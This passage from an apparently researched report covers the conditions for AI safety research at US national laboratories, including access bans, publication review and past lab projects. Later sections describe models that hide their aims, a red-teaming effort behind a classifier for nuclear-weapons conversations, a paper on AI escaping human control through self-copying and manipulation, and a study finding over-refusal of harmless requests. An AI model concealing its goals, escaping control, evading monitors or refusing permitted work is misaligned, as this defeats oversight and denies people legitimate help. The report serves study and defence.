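The bill covers access to a laboratory's "premises, information, or technology", so it would apply to remote login as well as visits. It would also end access already granted on the day it became law, so a Chinese researcher halfway through an analysis on Perlmutter would lose their account that day.

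The Secretary could grant a waiver after consulting the department's head of intelligence and a senior FBI official, if the benefits to the country outweighed the risks. This test is easier to meet than the one in section 6222, and the Secretary would have to inform Congress within 30 days after granting the waiver instead of 30 days before the visit. Even so, few officials would want to be responsible for approving a Chinese student's account when members of Congress were looking for reasons to object.

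The bill has no exemption for laboratory employees. It defines an "assignee" as anyone a laboratory has approved for access for more than 30 consecutive days, and that definition could easily include a Chinese citizen on the laboratory's staff.

#### The amendment to the defence bill

In June 2026 Austin Scott, a Republican representative from Georgia, proposed a harsher penalty in *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026). The amendment would cut off the department's fiscal year 2027 funding for any laboratory that let a visitor from a "country of concern", such as China, into a non-public area. It exempts permanent residents and anyone employed by the department or the laboratory's contractor.

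The amendment has no waiver. As written, it could cost Berkeley a year of funding from the department for admitting one Chinese student to one office. No director would take that chance, so the amendment would work as a ban even if the department never withheld any money.

Remote users would probably keep their access. The amendment counts people who ask for information or technology as visitors, but a laboratory would lose its funding only for authorising someone's admission to an area. The summary in the House Republican Cloakroom's *H.R. 8800* describes a broader restriction than the amendment's text contains, which might lead cautious laboratories to close remote accounts too.

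#### Where they stand

The House adopted Scott's amendment by voice vote and passed the defence bill by 216 to 212 on 22 July 2026, according to Lee's *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* (2026). Most Democrats opposed the bill because of the war with Iran. Senate Democrats had blocked the Senate version for the same reason eight days earlier, as CBS News reported in *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections* (2026). House leaders also arranged to attach a disputed voter identification bill to the defence bill before sending it to the Senate.

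After the House vote, the defence bill still needed the Senate's approval. Congress usually completes this bill in December, after leaders of both chambers negotiate a common text, and they could easily drop Scott's amendment or add a waiver. The laboratories have to plan for the amendment until Congress settles the text.

The GATE Act has made less progress. The Senate version has six Republican co-sponsors and no recorded action since its introduction, according to AIP's *Guarding American Technology from Exploitation (GATE) Act* (2025). AIP's *Guarding American Technology from Exploitation Act of 2026* (2026) lists no co-sponsors for the House version. The Washington Free Beacon's *Congress Moves To Prohibit Foreign Adversaries From Accessing Sensitive US National Labs* (2026) predicted broad support from both parties, but no Democrat has co-sponsored either bill. Cotton's office blames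 Democrats on the Senate energy committee for blocking the act. Both bills will lapse when Congress ends in early January 2027, though sponsors can reintroduce them.

### How many people a wider ban would affect

In a June 2026 letter to the Secretary of Energy, Sen. Tom Cotton and a colleague gave the department's figures for Chinese citizens at the national laboratories in fiscal year 2025 (Sen. Tom Cotton's office, *Cotton, Lee to Wright*, 2026). There were about 1,900 short visits, 1,300 long research assignments and 2,100 employees. Chinese citizens also used the laboratories' user facilities more than 5,000 times, in person or remotely.

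These numbers can't be added together, because one person could make several visits and also use a facility remotely. Some of the employees presumably have green cards, so a ban would not affect them. The letter doesn't show how many work on AI, or at which laboratories.

Older figures measure different things. The Free Beacon cited a Senate Intelligence Committee finding that about 40,000 foreign citizens received some form of access in fiscal year 2023, more than 8,000 of them from China and Russia. It also repeated a figure of 28,028 Chinese visitors over the three years to August 2024, but described it first as trips and then as people. Still, Chinese citizens are clearly a large part of the laboratories' foreign community, and excluding them would be a major change.

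Excluding Chinese researchers would harm AI more than most fields. MacroPolo, a think tank that studied China's economy, tracked where researchers with papers at a leading AI conference in 2022 had studied and worked. Among those in the top fifth who worked at American institutions, 38% had earned their first degrees in China and 37% in the United States. A first degree is only a rough guide to nationality, and many of these people have since become citizens or permanent residents. But a safety group that could not hire recent Chinese graduates would rule out a large share of the field's best young researchers.

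Many Chinese researchers settle in the United States. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace found in 2025 that, of 100 leading Chinese AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did. The exemption for permanent residents would eventually help researchers like these. It would help students and postdoctoral researchers, who do much of the daily work in AI, less because applicants born in China often wait years for a green card.

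Suspicion can also deter people who are legally allowed in. After the Wen Ho Lee case, Asian-American academic groups called on scientists to boycott jobs at the weapons laboratories. In a 2023 paper, Yu Xie and colleagues reported a survey of about 1,300 university researchers of Chinese descent in the United States. Of these, 72% did not feel safe as academic researchers, and 61% had thought about leaving the country. People with strong feelings may have been more likely to answer, and the survey covered universities rather than national laboratories. The survey is still a reason to expect that a ban would deter some American citizens from applying to the laboratories.

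Losing staff can also create a security risk. Geraldine Richmond, an under secretary under President Biden, warned that the weapons laboratories would lay off nearly 1,000 employees to comply with the 2025 ban and that foreign rivals might recruit them, MeriTalk reported. That number seems too high for a ban that exempts permanent residents, and may reflect confusion with the federal job cuts of the same month. Her broader point is reasonable, because China can more easily recruit a scientist who has just lost an American job.

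### The example project's Chinese member

The table assumes the Chinese member is a visiting researcher without a green card. The last two columns show what would change if Congress passed either proposal as currently written.

| Place of work | On site now | Remote login now | Scott's amendment | GATE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berkeley, or Oak Ridge's open computing centre | Yes, after screening | Yes, after screening | Remote only | Neither, without a waiver |
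| Livermore, in an area that supports NNSA's work | No, without a certified waiver | Unclear in law; the laboratory may refuse | Remote at most | Neither, without a waiver |
| Livermore, in a separate civilian area | Possibly, after screening | Possibly, after screening | Remote at most | Neither, without a waiver |
| A classified area or network at any laboratory | No | No | No | No |

The whole team could work in one room at Berkeley today, and at Oak Ridge it could share one set of files on Frontier. The main risks are slow approval and an unexpected restriction under the risk matrix. If Scott's amendment became law, Berkeley could still hire the team's Chinese member as an employee, but only if it had a suitable job and the person's visa allowed it.

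At Livermore the team would probably have to split up from the start. The Chinese member could stay at the university and study the open-weight model on computers there, while the others worked at the laboratory and met their colleague off site. This would work for a project with no secrets. But if the Chinese member wrote the tools for reading the model's internal activity, someone else would have to run them at Livermore and describe each failure by phone.

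Before applying for computing time, the team should find out whether the laboratory will give every member an account. Because approval can change during a project, the team should also keep a copy of its code and data at the university.

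## How research is reviewed before publication

A Los Alamos scientist must put a paper through the laboratory's release system before sending it to a journal. Berkeley Lab often learns of its scientists' papers from software that finds them after publication. A university team that uses the Frontier supercomputer without joining a laboratory normally doesn't need a laboratory's permission to publish. The same federal policy on open research applies in all three cases, but the number of people who must approve a paper varies widely.

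### The 1985 directive

In the early 1980s, U.S. officials worried that the Soviet Union was learning too much from open American science. President Reagan responded in September 1985 with National Security Decision Directive 189. Under this policy, fundamental research should stay unrestricted as far as possible, and the government should classify any research that it must control for national security. Officials may restrict unclassified, federally funded fundamental research only if a statute allows it. The George W. Bush administration reaffirmed the policy in 2001.

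Sandia National Laboratories (2015) taught its staff that fundamental research, as usually defined, is basic or applied work whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share, as opposed to proprietary research or product development. A project no longer qualifies if the researchers accept limits on publication or if the sponsor must approve the paper first. A sponsor may review the paper without changing the project's status.

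The example project's team should therefore read its funding agreement closely. A clause giving NNSA 30 days to comment would do little harm, but one requiring NNSA's consent could take the project out of the category. Export controls might then apply to unpublished code that the team shares with its Chinese member.

The directive has gaps. Agencies also restrict controlled unclassified information, such as some details of security at nuclear plants, and they can base a category of such information on government-wide policy instead of a statute. The directive does not require a laboratory manager to approve a paper, either.

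Executive Order 13526, which covers most secrets outside the nuclear field, forbids officials to classify information to prevent embarrassment, or to classify basic research that has no clear connection to national security. Nuclear weapons information falls under the Atomic Energy Act and is secret from the moment anyone produces it until the government declassifies it.

### From draft to preprint at Los Alamos

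All three weapons laboratories follow the department's orders on classification and technical information, but each has its own forms. At Los Alamos, authors use an online system called the Review and Approval System for Scientific and Technical Information (RASSTI). Templeton (2021) explained it to colleagues screen by screen in *National Security Research Center RASSTI for NSRC Articles*.

The author enters the title, the document type and the funding project's codes, states whether anything in the paper might be patentable, and uploads a PDF. The author also names a "derivative classifier" and the author's line manager as reviewers, who must be different people. After both have finished, the laboratory's Classification Office reviews the paper and gives it an LA-UR ("Los Alamos unlimited release") number. The author can then post the preprint.

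A derivative classifier compares a document with official guides that list what is secret. *A Handbook for Derivative Classifiers at Los Alamos National Laboratory* (Sinkula, 2018) says that classifiers need a Q clearance and are almost always senior staff with expertise in a physical science or engineering. They may not classify information that the guides don't cover, and they shouldn't review a subject they don't understand well. These rules protect the example project from a reviewer who simply dislikes its findings. They could also slow the project if few classifiers know much about language models.

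Classifiers must watch for harmless facts that reveal a secret when combined. A large collection of public facts can also become secret because of how someone selected and arranged them. A paper on whether models hide their aims would rarely raise these problems, but a set of 2,000 test questions about building a nuclear weapon easily could, even if every answer came from a published book.

#### Other checks

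Classifiers don't check for export controls or personal data, so other people have to. Sandia National Laboratories' rules treated all technical information as export-controlled until a reviewer found it to be public, according to the laboratory's *2013 Annual Awareness Training*. The author, line manager or programme owner makes decisions about other sensitive but unclassified information if the classification guides don't settle the matter.

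Code goes through a longer review than a paper. Muenchausen, Badura and colleagues (2019), in *What is IP and why should you care?*, showed Los Alamos staff a 13-step process for software. A classification reviewer examines the program, the author discloses it to the laboratory's intellectual property staff, and the line manager approves it. Specialists then check it for secrets and export controls. In some cases the sponsor must also agree. The laboratory notifies the department or NNSA and waits for a response before releasing the code. The author must disclose the program again if its purpose changes significantly or a new sponsor starts funding it.

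Data also needs approval. *How can I submit a dataset for review through RASSTI?* (Cain 2020) advised authors to upload a description and a few examples, and to arrange for the reviewers to see the rest. The team in the example project would probably want to release a paper, a detection tool and many gigabytes of recorded model activity. At Los Alamos, this could require three reviews, and the team might rewrite the tool several times before the first review ended.

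#### The exemption for open subjects

Papers in a "designated unclassified subject area" don't need the Classification Office's review. The department can approve a field as one if it neither uses nor produces classified or sensitive information, as the Los Alamos user guide *Designated Unclassified Subject Areas (DUSAs)* (1995) explained. Authors still submit these papers through RASSTI, but Sinkula lists them as the only public documents about the laboratory's work that are exempt from the office's review.

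A safety group should ask about this before it agrees to join a weapons laboratory. A study of a public model with public prompts seems to fit the definition well. The group would lose the exemption for any paper that used NNSA's own models or secret test data.

#### Appeals

An author who disagrees with a classifier can first discuss it with the classifier, then go to the Classification Office. The next step is a written challenge, which goes through the Los Alamos field office to NNSA's classification officer, who works on it with the department's Office of Classification. The author can also go directly to the Office of Classification. Sinkula's handbook forbids retribution against anyone who makes a challenge.

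An interagency panel hears final appeals over information classified under the executive order. According to the National Archives' *Classification Challenges*, an author can go to the panel if the agency hasn't answered the original challenge within 120 days, or an internal appeal within 90. A dispute could therefore last seven months before the panel considered it. These appeals concern only classification, so they don't help an author whose line manager refuses to sign or keeps asking for revisions.

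### From draft to preprint at Berkeley

Berkeley Lab does no classified research, so it checks for problems mainly when a project begins. According to the laboratory's *Research Data Security*, scientists who plan new research ask their division director whether the department's risk matrix restricts the subject, and the director can consult a specialist. Staff check again when the laboratory signs an agreement with an outside customer, brings in new people, or sends someone to a country such as China. Most research isn't restricted, but a restricted project needs extra review and its own data management plan.

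A scientist with an unrestricted paper has much less to do. Berkeley Lab's publications system searches commercial and public databases for its scientists' work, then emails them to ask whether a paper is theirs, which suggests that a central office doesn't have to approve every paper in advance. An older Berkeley Lab rule was stricter about the lab's own website. It required the patent department and the staff who coordinate reports to clear technical documents before anyone posted them there.

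Under guidance from OSTI, the department's Office of Scientific and Technical Information, a manager at every site, including the Science laboratories, must ensure that staff review technical information for sensitive content and mark it properly before it is released. Pacific Northwest, a Science laboratory that does some classified work, runs papers through a release system and numbers them, much as Los Alamos does. The example project's team therefore shouldn't assume that every Science laboratory follows Berkeley's practice.

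Export control is usually simpler for open research. Berkeley Lab's *Export Control Regulatory Agencies* explains that the main civilian export rules don't cover technology or software that comes from fundamental research and is intended for publication. Sandia's training began by assuming that the rules do apply, although the law is the same at both laboratories. That caution makes sense at a laboratory where some papers may describe missile parts, but it puts the burden of proof on researchers whose papers are harmless.

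### An outside user's manuscript

If the team stays at its university and wins time on Frontier, it writes the paper, acknowledges the computing programme and posts the preprint. Oak Ridge's classifiers and managers do not normally take part in this. The team still has to follow any terms it accepted for borrowed data or model weights, and its university may also have rules.

One co-author from a weapons laboratory can bring a university team's paper under that laboratory's review. When a Los Alamos scientist joins a large outside collaboration, Los Alamos National Laboratory's *What can I do in RASSTI if I have a very long list of authors* requires the submission to name at least the first author and every Los Alamos author. The university team should agree on its authors early and submit the paper for review well before a conference deadline.

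### The duty to publish

The department also requires its researchers to make their results public. According to the University of Oregon's *DOE Data Management*, researchers must now give OSTI the accepted version of a journal article by the day it is published and make its underlying data freely available at the same time. Since 1 October 2025, new funding awards have also required a plan for sharing data. Under the previous policy, readers might have to wait 12 months for the free version, as Los Alamos National Laboratory told its authors.

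These rules apply to both kinds of laboratory and help outside scientists, who can check a detection tool against its data as soon as the paper comes out. But they take effect only when there is an article, so leaving an awkward result unpublished does not break the public-access policy.

The department's order on technical information puts these duties into the laboratories' contracts. The version approved in October 2024 covered contractors' research whether or not the department sponsored it, so it would also have applied to a safety group funded by a charity. The department replaced that order in July 2026 with *Scientific and Technical Information Management* (2026). A laboratory keeps its old obligations until the department changes its contract. Fermilab lists the new order from 18 August 2026.

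The 2026 order also supports President Trump's May 2025 order on "gold standard science", in which he told agencies to make federally funded science transparent and reproducible and to accept negative results as worthwhile. A team whose detection tool had failed could quote the 2025 order to a manager reluctant to publish the result. But that order put political appointees in charge of alleged violations, and many scientists fear that appointees will use it against findings they dislike.

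### New rules on sensitive technology and AI

#### The 2026 risk matrix

The Department of Energy's risk matrix affects publication as well as access. The public version lists the safer "green" and "yellow" topics but omits the restricted "red" ones. *The Science & Technology (S&T) Risk Matrix* (2026), a revision that took effect in April 2026, gives more attention to AI and adds Belarus to the countries concerned.

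If a project is red, its manuscripts count as controlled unclassified information until the laboratory approves them for release. The laboratory should also notify the programme office that paid for the work before publication. The Department of Energy's *Introduction to the Science & Technology (S&T) Risk Matrix* (2022) was stricter, and treated all the work in a red area as controlled information. The newer marking is temporary, because the department expects the laboratory to publish the research eventually. It is still in some tension with the 1985 directive, which made classification the normal way to control research, since the matrix exists largely to protect American economic competitiveness.

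The example project looks green, a category that includes basic AI research of the kind scientists ordinarily publish and research that a funding agreement explicitly designates as releasable. The team should ask its sponsor to put that designation in the agreement. Work becomes yellow if, for example, a new program is expected to make training or running a model about ten times more efficient on the latest GPUs. A yellow topic goes on a watch list, and the laboratory may limit access. Early research is rarely red, and officials judge a technology by what it can already do rather than what its inventors hope it will do.

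#### Data and models in the Genesis Mission

The executive order that began the Genesis Mission directed the Secretary of Energy to write rules for outside partners. The rules must specify who owns inventions and who may license them, protect trade secrets, and set strict, uniform standards for access to the Mission's data, models and computers. Partners must also comply with classification, privacy and export-control law.

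Even before the Mission, the Department of Energy's *Artificial Intelligence Compliance Plan* (2025) required staff to consult the department's lawyers if a model needed training data with any protective marking. A model trained on such data may reproduce parts of it, which makes its weights hard to release.

Before starting work, a safety team studying one of the Mission's models would therefore need written answers on whether it could publish the model's outputs, describe the model's internal activity, and name the model in a paper about concealment. A team using a public open-weight model can avoid most of these questions.

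### Evidence of lost openness

A laboratory can block a paper, delay it or remove parts of it. Its scientists can also avoid a question because they expect trouble. There is some evidence that each of these happens, but much of it is indirect and little of it concerns AI.

#### Blocked papers

The best-known case at a weapons laboratory began in 2013, when James Doyle, a nonproliferation specialist at Los Alamos, published an article in the journal *Survival* that argued for abolishing nuclear weapons. Doyle had written it on his own time, and the laboratory's classification staff had cleared it. After congressional staff asked about the article, Los Alamos decided that it contained classified information. The laboratory dismissed Doyle in July 2014, citing budget cuts, but Doyle believed he was being punished for the article.

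Doyle's case shows that an author can still be at risk after a paper receives an LA-UR number. It is a poor guide to how managers would treat a paper on language models, because Doyle was writing about nuclear weapons policy, the most sensitive subject at the laboratory.

The laboratories don't routinely publish figures for how many papers their reviewers reject, but release numbers show roughly how many they approve. Los Alamos gave Templeton's guide the number LA-UR-21-31475 on 18 November 2021. Numbers from other years suggest that the count restarts at about 20,000 each January. If so, the laboratory had approved roughly 11,500 items by that date and was on course for about 13,000 in the year, or some 35 a day. Many would have been slides, posters or training papers like Templeton's, but at that rate the laboratory was probably not refusing most of what its staff submitted.

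#### Delayed and shortened papers

Los Alamos authors write their own deadline in the notes to reviewers, and neither Templeton nor Sinkula gives a standard review time. Staffing records provide indirect evidence of how long reviews take. Department evaluators found in 2017 that the Classification Office had too few people, and the problem remained at a second review in 2019. Staff surveyed for that review repeatedly described the office as overworked, according to the Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Allegation of Unauthorized Derivative Classifier Reviewing Documents* (2022). The laboratory then changed the job's grading to attract experienced scientists, and by August 2021 evaluators considered the staffing adequate.

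An overworked office probably took longer to review papers, but the inspectors didn't measure that. Sandia National Laboratories may have faced similar pressure. Its *Guide to Completing Sandia's Review & Approval Online Form* (2007) told student interns not to ask for urgent reviews because there were too many of them.

AI may lengthen the queue for review. In *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce*, DeBardeleben (2026) asked what would limit science if AI did most computer-based research better and more cheaply than people, without predicting that it will. In that case, software could become so cheap to produce that scientists might treat it as disposable, which would disrupt institutions' systems for reviewing and licensing code. DeBardeleben, who works at Los Alamos, already sees scientists producing many more programs with AI agents. A team that tolerates a 13-step release process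 for a program it maintains for ten years would hardly tolerate it for one it replaces within days.

Researchers, rather than their laboratory, sometimes decide what to cut from a paper. *Toward Reliable, Safe, and Secure LLMs for Scientific Applications* (2026), by Chaturvedi, Bergerson and Mallick of Argonne, prints shortened versions of prompts that got AI models to give dangerous scientific advice. The paper describes this as responsible disclosure and offers the full prompts on request to anyone who wants to verify the results. Many safety researchers at universities and companies do the same. Shortening the prompts makes the work harder for readers to check, but the three researchers chose to do it and told readers they had.

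Political pressure can also change what Office of Science laboratories publish. In August 2017, a staff member at Pacific Northwest asked Jennifer Bowen, an ecologist at Northeastern University who had won access to the laboratory's instruments, to remove "global warming" and "climate change" from the public summary of her project. The staff member was passing on a request connected with the President's budget. Bowen could still do the research, but the request reached an outside user of an open facility, who would not have dealt with a classification officer.

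#### Questions nobody asks

Scientists who censor themselves leave no rejected manuscripts, so the best evidence of self-censorship comes from asking them. In a survey published in 2008, the sociologist Joanna Kempner questioned 82 health researchers whose federal grants had come under political attack in 2003. About half had since removed controversial words from their grant applications, and about a quarter had dropped whole topics. These researchers studied subjects such as sexual behaviour and drug use, and worked under a different federal department from the national laboratories. There seems to be no comparable survey of AI researchers at the laboratories.

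There is reason to expect some of the same behaviour at a weapons laboratory, where a scientist has to name a classifier and a manager for each paper and can guess which subjects will lead to long discussions. A young researcher with a two-year appointment may well avoid those subjects. At an Office of Science laboratory, the pressure is more likely to come from the next funding call. The Commerce Department removed "safety" from the name of its AI Safety Institute in June 2025, and an applicant who noticed might describe a study of deceptive models as work on reliability, which would do little harm if only the wording changed.

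### Frank papers from Los Alamos

Staff at the weapons laboratories publish freely about AI, and some bluntly criticise their own government. In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) argued that America's current defence plans cannot by themselves keep the country safe as AI improves. Generous works in Los Alamos's National Security AI Office. The three criticised the government's slow purchasing of AI and warned that the national laboratories were doing too little work to avoid a strategic surprise. They also discussed AI systems that escape human control, and cited public research on models that deceive their overseers and hide their goals.

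DeBardeleben acknowledged that if AI can do mathematics and write algorithms with public information and rented computers, national laboratories have no special advantage in that work. The weapons laboratories are a partial exception because they have secret data that nobody can assemble elsewhere.

These papers are good evidence that Los Alamos doesn't suppress discussion of dangerous AI or demand praise for current policy. They are less useful for predicting what would happen to an unwelcome experimental result, because an NNSA official could welcome both papers. Generous and colleagues wanted the weapons laboratories to do much more AI work, and DeBardeleben saw lasting value in what those laboratories hold. A finding that NNSA had bought a deceptive model would be less welcome, and there is no public example of a weapons laboratory handling such a finding.

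### Which of the example project's findings could cause trouble

The table gives the most likely treatment of five possible findings under the current rules.

| Finding | Berkeley | Los Alamos or Livermore | Outside user of Frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| The public model conceals its aims | Publish | Publish after routine review | Publish |
| The team's detection tool doesn't work | Publish | Publish after routine review, perhaps with a reluctant sponsor | Publish |
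| A model that a federal agency has bought conceals its aims | Depends on the terms of access | Depends on the terms, and on whether the agency uses it for secret work | Depends on the terms of access |
| A model's answer seems to contain weapon design details | Stop and ask the department | Classification review; probably withhold the answer | Stop and ask the department |
| A model trained on NNSA's secret data conceals its aims | No access | Probably classified, at least in part | No access |

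Researchers at any of the three hosts could publish the planned project's main result. The classification guides are unlikely to cover it, and a classifier is not allowed to classify what they don't cover. The executive order's ban on classifying information to prevent embarrassment should also protect the second finding from classification, though a line manager could still delay its publication for months without citing any rule.

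The fourth finding poses an unusual problem at a weapons laboratory, because the team might test for concealment by asking the model about something it should refuse to discuss, such as a bomb, and the model might answer. The Atomic Energy Act makes no exception for information that a model guesses. Under the department's "no comment" policy, cleared staff may not tell uncleared people whether apparently secret information in public sources is correct. A cleared Livermore scientist could recognise that an answer was accurate but be unable to tell the team's university members why it had to be removed from the paper. The simplest precaution is to test with harmless secrets, such as a password that the team invents.

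The third finding matters most to the public and is the hardest to predict. If the agency uses the same model that anyone can download, the team can test the public copy and publish without the agency's permission. If the agency has a special version, the team must ask for access, and the agency can set conditions on it. A weapons laboratory is more likely to get that access, but it is also more likely to accept a condition that the agency must approve the paper, and the project would then no longer count as fundamental research.

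## What AI safety work each kind of laboratory has done

The published record does not clearly show that Science laboratories have produced more open safety research than weapons laboratories, even though the rules on money, entry and publication suggest they should. Los Alamos, a weapons laboratory, has run a randomised experiment on AI and biological risk and published every participant's result. Oak Ridge, a Science laboratory, set up its centre for AI security with partners from the Air Force and the Department of Homeland Security.

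### Can AI help a novice in a biology laboratory?

In July 2024, Los Alamos and OpenAI announced a study of whether AI could help people carry out biological experiments. A chatbot that can coach a student through a difficult procedure might also coach a terrorist. Researchers call this help "uplift". They had mostly measured it with written tasks, such as planning an experiment, which don't show whether someone can do the work with real cells and instruments.

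Los Alamos, OpenAI and the White House all helped choose the study's question. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory (2024), the study would follow OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for tracking dangerous abilities in its models. In an executive order on AI, President Biden had also asked the national laboratories to help evaluate advanced models. OpenAI (2024) planned to test both experts and novices with GPT-4o, which could take in speech and images as well as text.

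*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025), the published study, was more modest. It involved ten Los Alamos employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory. Five could use the internet and ChatGPT o1, a reasoning model that answers in text, and the other five could use only the internet. Each participant had three days to put a ring of foreign DNA into *E. coli* bacteria, get the bacteria to make proinsulin (which the body turns into insulin) and prepare a sample for testing.

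On the first attempt, three of the five people with ChatGPT finished all three days, compared with one of the five without it. After a second attempt the totals were four and three, and tests confirmed proinsulin in three samples from the ChatGPT group and two from the other. The researchers acknowledged that these numbers are too small to support a firm conclusion. If ChatGPT had made no difference, its group would still have come out at least that far ahead on the first attempt about one time in four by chance. Experts also helped participants who got stuck, which makes ChatGPT's effect harder to isolate.

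In an early version of their study, Romero-Severson and colleagues had volunteers use a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak. The volunteers found it distracting, and it often told them to press a red button on equipment that had no red button. Switching to o1 seemed to solve this, but some participants complained that its long answers slowed them down. The researchers suggested that AI companies might limit misuse by having models refuse to explain how to operate particular laboratory machines.

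They also advised future researchers to focus less on statistical significance and more on recording exactly where people go wrong. This advice is only partly convincing because, although close observation can show how AI helps a novice, an official who wants to know whether AI makes an attack more likely still needs a comparison large enough to measure the effect.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomised trial run by a group outside the national laboratories. In it, 153 novices attempted five tasks modelled on building a virus from its genetic sequence. Access to language models made no significant difference to how many completed the central tasks. Researchers evidently don't need a weapons laboratory to do this work, even on a larger scale.

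The Los Alamos pilot counts as open safety research in most respects. Readers can see the procedure, the materials and each person's results, but they can't obtain o1's weights and could repeat the test only while OpenAI offered the model. Los Alamos paid for the study with laboratory-directed research funds and a fellowship for the lead author. OpenAI supplied the models and technical advice, but none of its staff are authors, and the paper openly describes faults in OpenAI's products.

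The laboratory's publicity was less careful. Five months before the paper appeared, Los Alamos National Laboratory's *The science behind human-AI interactions in biological research* (2025) said the findings showed ways AI can improve novices' skills, but did not mention that there were only ten participants. The paper came out 17 months after the original announcement, by which time Los Alamos was running a newer OpenAI model, o3, on Venado.

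After this study began, Congress limited what NNSA can spend its AI money on. A similar study today might conflict with that limit because a biological experiment has no obvious link to nuclear weapons.

### Flagging dangerous conversations about nuclear weapons

In April 2024 NNSA began testing whether Anthropic's Claude AI models could help someone develop a nuclear weapon. Its staff spent a year red-teaming Claude in a secure environment. They then gave Anthropic a list of signs that a conversation might concern weapons development rather than nuclear medicine, energy or policy. NNSA kept the list at a classification level that let Anthropic's staff use it.

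Anthropic turned the list into a classifier, which here means a program that labels conversations as harmful or harmless, not a person who reviews laboratory papers. NNSA had to protect its secrets and Anthropic its users' conversations, so Anthropic made up test prompts, more than 300 according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. NNSA checked the program's labels, and Anthropic used NNSA's comments to improve the program.

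In this test the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts, flagged none of the harmless ones, and labeled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. These figures imply that about 73% of the prompts were harmful, so a set of 300 would have contained only about 80 harmless ones. A classifier that makes no mistakes on 80 harmless prompts could still wrongly flag nearly 4% of harmless prompts in a larger sample.

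That uncertainty matters because dangerous conversations are rare. If ten out of 100,000 real conversations about nuclear subjects are dangerous and the false-alarm rate is 1%, the classifier would catch nine or ten of the dangerous ones but also flag about 1,000 harmless ones. A person or another program would have to review all the flagged conversations.

The classifier wrongly flagged some conversations about events in the Middle East when Anthropic tried it on a share of Claude's real traffic. A second system, which summarises groups of flagged conversations, correctly identified these as discussions of the news. The classifier also caught test prompts from Anthropic's own red-teamers, who didn't know it was running. Anthropic judged that the classifier worked well but gave no error rates for real use.

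This is useful safety work on a question that NNSA is unusually well qualified to answer, but it isn't open safety research. Anthropic planned to share its approach with other AI companies through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, but published only the overall scores, without the list of warning signs, the test prompts or the program. Withholding these was reasonable, because anyone who knew the warning signs could phrase their questions to avoid them. Anthropic didn't say in its account who paid for NNSA's part.

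The partnership also depended on politics. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Designated Supply Chain Risk, Loses US Work in AI Feud* (2026) reports that on 27 February 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, after the company quarrelled with defence officials over safeguards on its technology. Salem reported in *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* that the Department of Energy began reviewing all its contracts with the company and uses of its technology. The order covered the whole government, so a team at Berkeley that relied on Claude would have had the same problem as one at Livermore. The example project is safer in this respect because the team can keep its own copy of an open-weight model.

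### Testing models for the government

Much of the laboratories' testing of commercial AI models began with instructions from the federal government. In an October 2024 memorandum, President Biden told the Department of Energy, acting mainly through NNSA, to develop quick tests of whether AI models add to nuclear and radiological risks. The next month the Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), set up a task force on AI and national security. Its members included the Department of Energy, ten national laboratories, and defence, homeland security and health agencies.

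There are only three weapons laboratories, so at least seven of those ten must have been laboratories of other kinds. Government testing for security risks is therefore not limited to NNSA's sites, and a safety group at an Office of Science laboratory could be asked to help with it.

Outsiders can learn very little from this work. The institute had signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 that gave it access to new models before release, and the companies have commercial secrets to protect. Detailed results of a test on nerve gas or plutonium could also help someone make a weapon. But if officials publish only a general assurance that a model is safe, other scientists can't tell how hard the test was.

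### Livermore's papers with university teams

Livermore researchers have also joined studies that anyone can read and repeat. Bhavya Kailkhura, a machine-learning scientist at the laboratory, co-authored two published in 2024. One of them, *TrustLLM* by Sun, Huang and colleagues, tested 16 language models on more than 30 datasets for truthfulness, safety, fairness, robustness, privacy and ethics. Proprietary models generally did better than open-weight ones. Some models were so cautious that they refused harmless requests, which made them less useful.

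The second paper, *Decoding Compressed Trust* by Hong, Duan and colleagues, tested whether language models remain trustworthy after compression. Developers often compress a model so that it runs on cheaper hardware, then check that it still answers questions accurately. Storing each weight with less precision did little harm to trustworthiness down to four bits, but three bits caused serious damage. Deleting half the weights also made the models much less trustworthy. A government agency could miss this loss of trustworthiness if it approved a full-sized model and then installed a compressed one.

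Neither study concerns nuclear weapons. They are good evidence that Livermore lets its staff take part in open AI safety research and publish unfavourable results about well-known models. They are weaker evidence of how Livermore would treat a safety group of its own, because it contributed only a small part of the work of large teams centred on universities.

### AI outside human control

The weapons laboratories' most direct discussion of AI systems that act against people's wishes is a November 2025 paper by Generous and two colleagues at Los Alamos. They considered what would happen if a powerful AI system could copy itself, obtain its own computers and manipulate people. They doubted that threats of retaliation, which deter governments because governments have something to lose, would work on a machine with very different motives.

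They proposed monitoring AI systems more closely, including on a powerful computer not connected to other networks, where researchers could study dangerous behaviour in realistic conditions. They also proposed keeping emergency teams ready in case an AI system escaped control, and being more secretive about how people detect malicious AI.

The example project's team could use an isolated computer to test whether its altered models would try to copy themselves if they had the chance, with no risk of a copy reaching the open internet. Weapons laboratories have long experience of running isolated networks.

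The call for secrecy is harder to reconcile with open research. Generous and colleagues pointed out that companies train AI models on public text, including descriptions of methods for catching misbehaving AI systems. They compared this to handing war plans to an enemy. The example project would do what they warn against, because its team plans to publish a tool for detecting hidden aims.

Their argument has some merit, since a model trained on descriptions of a test may behave differently when it recognises one. But secrecy also stops other scientists from checking a detection tool for faults, and it isn't the only remedy. AI companies can remove papers about detection from their training data, and some researchers already put a marker in their test files to make this easier. This depends on the companies cooperating, so it would work better for American developers who care about the problem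 than for those who don't.

Generous and colleagues left the isolated computer out of their list of what NNSA's laboratories could do soon. Their main proposal was an "AI Factory for Defense Science", which would run large numbers of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) on a supercomputer. The agents would look for new threats and develop new defence technology. Generous and colleagues guessed that adversaries were already using such systems, or soon would be, to produce and assess tens of thousands of military breakthroughs a week, but they gave no evidence for that number.

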